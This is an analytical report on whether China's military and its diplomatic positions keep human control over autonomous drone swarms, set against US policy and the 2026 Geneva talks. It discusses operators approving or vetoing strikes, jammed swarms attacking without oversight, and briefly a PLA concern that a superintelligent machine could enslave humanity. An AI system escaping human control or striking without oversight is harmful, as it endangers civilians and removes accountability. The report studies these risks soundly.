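A swarm could leave the decision to attack to software, whereas a captain who attacks without asking permission is still a person making that decision. China has published no rule on when its forces may let software decide. It has told the United Nations which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable, but its definition probably wouldn't cover any swarm that China has shown.

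### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and attacking.

- **In the loop:** the weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. China's robot wolves work this way, according to their project manager.
- **On the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. Many warships have guns that can work this way against incoming missiles, which leave the crew only seconds to react.
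- **Out of the loop:** people have no part in the attack after launch.

The terms work well for one weapon with one target, but they are less clear for a swarm, because its operator might approve anything from a whole mission to a single strike.

| What a person approves | Example | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A mission | Destroy the air defences around a port | Where to look, what to attack and when |
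| An area | Attack enemy forces on this airfield | Which objects there are enemy forces |
| A class of target | Attack missile launchers and nothing else | Whether an object is a missile launcher |
| A single strike | Hit this launcher now | The route and the angle of attack |

A commander can combine these approvals and add a time limit. Suppose one swarm may attack any missile launcher in a 10-by-10-kilometre square for an hour, and another may attack any in a 1-by-1-kilometre square for five minutes. The first approval covers 100 times the area for 12 times as long. If trucks that look like launchers are spread evenly, the first swarm's software has about 1,200 times as many chances to hit one by mistake, although a person approved the same class of target in both cases.

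Approving every strike soon becomes impossible for one person. If 200 drones each propose one target within a minute, a lone operator has:

60 / 200 = 0.3 seconds for each

If a swarm sends one operator 200 proposed targets a minute, the operator has 0.3 seconds for each, about as long as it takes to press a button when a light comes on. If judging a target properly takes ten seconds, one person can handle six a minute, and the swarm would need 34 people to keep up. Software could help by merging duplicate reports. If the 200 proposals concern only 20 vehicles, the operator would have three seconds for each vehicle, but the software would be deciding which reports show the same vehicle.

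Moving the operator from in the loop, where they approve each attack, to on the loop, where they can veto attacks, makes the job manageable, but the operator will still miss most mistakes. Suppose the software proposes 200 attacks in a minute and is right 95% of the time, so ten proposals are wrong. An operator who needs two seconds to check a target can check 30 in that minute and will, on average, find one or two of the mistakes. The other eight or nine mistaken attacks go ahead unless someone stops the whole swarm.

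An operator on the loop can't stop an attack once jamming has cut the radio link, so the designers must decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact returns, waits or carries on. State television reported that one soldier can control more than 200 drones, but not what the drones do if they lose contact or which of the four kinds of approval the soldier gives.

### What China has told the UN

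The fullest statement of the official position is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Beijing submitted it to expert talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

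1. It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. People don't intervene in it or control it at any point during its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation and the target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities further than people expected.

China suggests a legal ban on weapons that have all five characteristics. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but they must always stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the law of war, which requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Each country would decide how to regulate these weapons.

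China gives several reasons for drawing the line so narrowly. It argues that autonomy in only some steps of an attack doesn't make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a drone that only gathers intelligence raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it is. A general ban could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defences and limit peaceful uses of the same technology. China also argues that widening the discussion will make it harder to agree on anything.

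The official position also separates using a weapon from developing it. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats told the CCW talks that they wanted a short protocol banning only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The 2022 paper is less explicit. It proposes to "prohibit such weapons systems", but its model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use and transfer of those lasers but not their development. China asks countries only for more "self-restraint" in research and development.

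A ban on use would allow an army to design, build and store a fully autonomous swarm, as long as it didn't launch one. Such bans can still have some effect. A 1925 treaty banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production. In the Second World War, the European powers kept large stocks but didn't use them against one another in battle, partly because they feared retaliation. Japan did use chemical weapons in China.

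### Would any real weapon meet the definition?

Critics object that a weapon could be very dangerous and still lack one of the five characteristics. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an article based partly on interviews with Chinese delegates, describes the definition as an "extremely high threshold" for regulation. The table applies the definition to an anti-personnel mine and to a swarm that an enemy has cut off from its operator.

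| China's condition | Anti-personnel mine | Swarm that has lost radio contact |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes, if armed |
| No human control during the task | Yes, once laid | Arguable, since a person set the mission |
| No way to stop it | Yes, for most mines | Only while the link is down |
| Kills regardless of the target | Yes | No, if it looks for military targets |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No, if its software is fixed before launch |

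Other rules cover mines, and China wants the talks to treat automatic weapons separately from autonomous ones. But if a mine, which kills whoever steps on it, meets only four of the five conditions, few drones will meet all five.

The last two conditions exclude the most weapons from the ban. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban limited to weapons that kill indiscriminately adds little. Armies also have no use for a swarm that attacks regardless of the target, since it would attack their own troops. Chinese swarms don't meet the fifth condition, learning, by the industry's own account. The China Electronics Technology Group institute that assessed the field in September 2026 wrote that swarms can't yet learn entirely by themselves during operations.

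The paper describes its list as "not limited to" these five characteristics. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban, although the wording sounds as though China might widen it.

The definition of acceptable weapons is stricter than this criticism suggests. If people must be able to suspend a weapon "at any time", a jammed swarm that keeps attacking isn't acceptable. But it also isn't unacceptable, because it lacks some of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Many of the weapons that armies are likely to build are neither acceptable nor unacceptable under these definitions, and the paper has no rule for them.

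The Chinese delegates interviewed for the article didn't consider their definition narrow. They expected rapid progress to produce weapons without any human oversight soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That is a reasonable argument for banning the most extreme weapons before anyone has them, as happened with blinding lasers, but it doesn't explain why a ban should cover only weapons with all five characteristics.

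Other official statements are less precise. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called on countries to obey the law of war and prevent misuse of AI weapons, and China (2025) repeated the principles in another UN paper. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, went further, warning against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and saying that all relevant weapons "must be put under human control", according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. A bilingual transcript of the briefing shows that Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he was partly criticising a rival. He didn't say whether approving a mission would count as control.

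China has made a more specific commitment about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them, the Jamestown Foundation notes. They made no similar agreement about drones.

### What do Chinese officers and scholars write?

These statements are government policy for diplomacy. The army had published no official policy of its own on the ethics of military AI when Mark Metcalf of the University of Virginia surveyed the subject in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (2022). He relied instead on a handful of articles in the PLA Daily and military journals. The Party vets the PLA Daily, so its articles show what officers may discuss, but they are opinions, not rules.

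Chinese military writing on autonomous weapons is often indirect. Recommending policy is the Party's job, so a military researcher who worries about these weapons may summarise Western scholars who share the worry. Zhu and Long (2019), two researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, fit this pattern. They reviewed an American book on autonomous weapons and described its central question as whether to let machines make life-and-death decisions. They found the book useful but noted that its author's viewpoint had limits.

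Chinese military writers usually discuss "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" rather than "autonomous weapons", according to Elsa Kania's study for Brookings (2020). The Chinese terms emphasize how cleverly a weapon finds and attacks its target, while "autonomous" raises the question of who controls it.

The main arguments for giving machines more freedom are speed and sparing soldiers. In a 2021 debate in the PLA Daily, a writer named Liang argued that unmanned systems would eventually conduct nearly all combat, so wars would cause very few human casualties. This is more plausible for soldiers than for civilians, who would still live where the machines fight. A 2022 article in the same newspaper described keeping a person in the loop as an intermediate stage and predicted that armies would move people onto the loop, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022). The China Arms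 Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) was more cautious, describing autonomous attack as usually a last resort, but it predicted that the practice would spread.

Sunny Cheung described to the Journal a "growing consensus" that machines could outperform people at some tactical missions. That view supports giving machines more autonomy, but an officer could agree with it and still want a person to approve every strike.

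Liang's opponent in the 2021 debate, Hong, argued that people must keep the "right to fire". Hong cited the number of civilians killed by American drones and blamed those deaths partly on the distance between the operators and the fighting. The example doesn't fully support the conclusion, because people piloted those drones and approved their strikes. It suggests that human control doesn't prevent civilian deaths when the people in control have poor information.

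Responsibility is a stronger argument. Wu and Qiao wrote in the PLA Daily in 2020 that if an intelligent weapon made a mistake, its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors would all share the blame, so it would be hard to hold any of them to account. Specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked in 2019 who would answer for a weapon that destroyed civilian targets by mistake. They also listed the danger that a superintelligent machine could enslave humanity. Zhang and Yang of the National University of Defense Technology concluded in 2021 that the best weapon combines a person's judgement with a machine's speed.

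More recently, three authors warned in the PLA Daily that widespread use of humanoid robots in war "could lead to indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", according to the South China Morning Post. They recommended legal and ethical research rather than a ban.

Zhu Qichao, who co-wrote the 2019 review, directs a strategy think tank at the National University of Defense Technology, which ran the 200-drone test. In the 2025 essay *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu observes that AI systems have in some situations grown from aids into "decision-making subjects", such as software that blocks cyberattacks or moves troops. Zhu writes that these systems may reduce human bias, but their reasoning can be impossible to inspect and groups of them may behave in ways nobody predicted, and both problems make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Zhu recommends explainable software and formal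 verification, a mathematical check that a program obeys its specification. Verification would help much more with a rule such as "never leave this area" than with "never attack a civilian", because a program can follow its instructions exactly and still mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

### Jamming, speed and the Party

Jamming and the speed of a swarm attack give the PLA practical reasons to let the software make more of the decisions. Competition with the United States adds to the pressure. Chinese experts often cite the American lead as a reason to speed up work on intelligent weapons, according to CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*.

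The Party's demand for control, however, discourages the PLA from making weapons fully autonomous. Metcalf considers this the PLA's main difficulty with military AI. The operator of an autonomous weapon has to give up control to the software at some point, and in 2022 Metcalf judged this unacceptable under PLA doctrine. Metcalf expected the PLA to hold back from full autonomy for a time, but to adopt it if the PLA solved the problem of control.

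This tension may be weaker than it looks, because autonomy takes authority from the operator and not necessarily from headquarters. Senior officers could set the area, targets and time limit before launch, and the software would apply their rules without the independent judgement that worries the Party in a junior officer. Leaders who value obedience could find it easier to trust this software than to trust captains, which the approach to command recently discussed in the PLA Daily would require.

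But software follows commands only if it works as designed. A swarm that attacked an American ship by mistake could start a war that Xi didn't want, and no commissar could correct it in time. The risk depends on the target. A radar is fairly easy to recognise from its signal, and there are few civilians around a warship at sea. In a city, a soldier and a civilian may look the same from above and stand a few metres apart.

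The most likely compromise is for the PLA to require strict central approval of the mission, area and class of target, but leave more of the decision about each strike to the software. It would probably allow this first against ships, radars and other drones. This is an inference from the PLA's incentives, and no public order confirms it.

*Machines in the Alleyways*, a CSET notice about an article in the Asian affairs magazine The Diplomat, suggests that the army may want to go further. It describes PLA-linked research on swarms for urban warfare, perhaps in Taiwan, and an ambition to let AI make battlefield decisions so that drones can strike with minimal oversight. Such research is evidence of interest in autonomy where it is most dangerous for civilians, but it doesn't show that anyone has authorized its use.

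The PLA's rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, are secret. Outsiders don't know which rank can release an armed swarm, whether the operator must approve each strike or what the drones do when they lose contact. They also don't know whether peacetime rules would still apply once a war began. The film of the Atlas swarm doesn't resolve any of these questions. Other armies also keep most of their rules of engagement secret, but many publish more of the policy behind them.

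### American policy

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike or ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Most such weapons need a review by senior officials before development and another before troops receive them. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they don't target people. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

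The directive is internal policy, not law, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. The Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. It is unclear whether the group will change the directive.

A dispute in 2026 tested how far AI suppliers can limit the use of their products. According to Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US government use its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance, and the government told agencies to phase out the company's products. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at the institute in Shanghai, said that language models are still too unpredictable and unstable. That criticism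 applies equally to the DeepSeek model that the PLA unit wanted to use in commanding an "unmanned cluster".

The phrases "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "human control" are both vague enough to allow a commander to approve an area and let software choose the individual targets. The United States opposes a binding treaty on such weapons but has published a procedure for reviewing them. China has published no comparable procedure, though it says it would support a treaty against a very narrow class of weapons.

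### The decision in Geneva

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from November 16, 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating rules. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, UN human rights chief Volker Türk wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people can't adequately understand, predict or control. Either category would cover far more weapons than China's five conditions. The first would include a swarm that hunts soldiers, even if it never made a mistake, and the second might include one whose designers couldn't predict its behaviour.

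A group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft due that year. The United States preferred to let each country impose its own controls in line with the law of war. It proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia also resisted binding rules, and a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

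The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, and just before 5 a.m. on November 21 the conference accepted a weaker text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), also based on the Guardian, quotes the new task as "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Experts have two years to write it.

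Journalists disagreed about whether this was progress. The Guardian reported a collapse, while The Science Diplomat saw an advance because governments had agreed to start developing rules after 13 years of discussion. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, emphasised the delay to 2028. These accounts are compatible, because the states that wanted a treaty now have a deadline for a text but no promise that it will be binding.

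China's role is harder to establish. Edwards quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying that about a dozen countries oppose a binding treaty, including the United States, Israel and Russia, but the group doesn't name China. The Chinese delegates, like the Americans and Russians, could have blocked the final text, but they let it pass. They gave up little by doing so, because the text doesn't commit China to a particular definition and leaves its 2022 proposal open.

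The definition will matter more once the experts start drafting a text. A legally binding text based on the five conditions could still leave every existing swarm unrestricted. Armies would have to do more to comply with a nonbinding text that required people to approve the area, the class of target and the time limit, although a country could ignore it without breaking the law.
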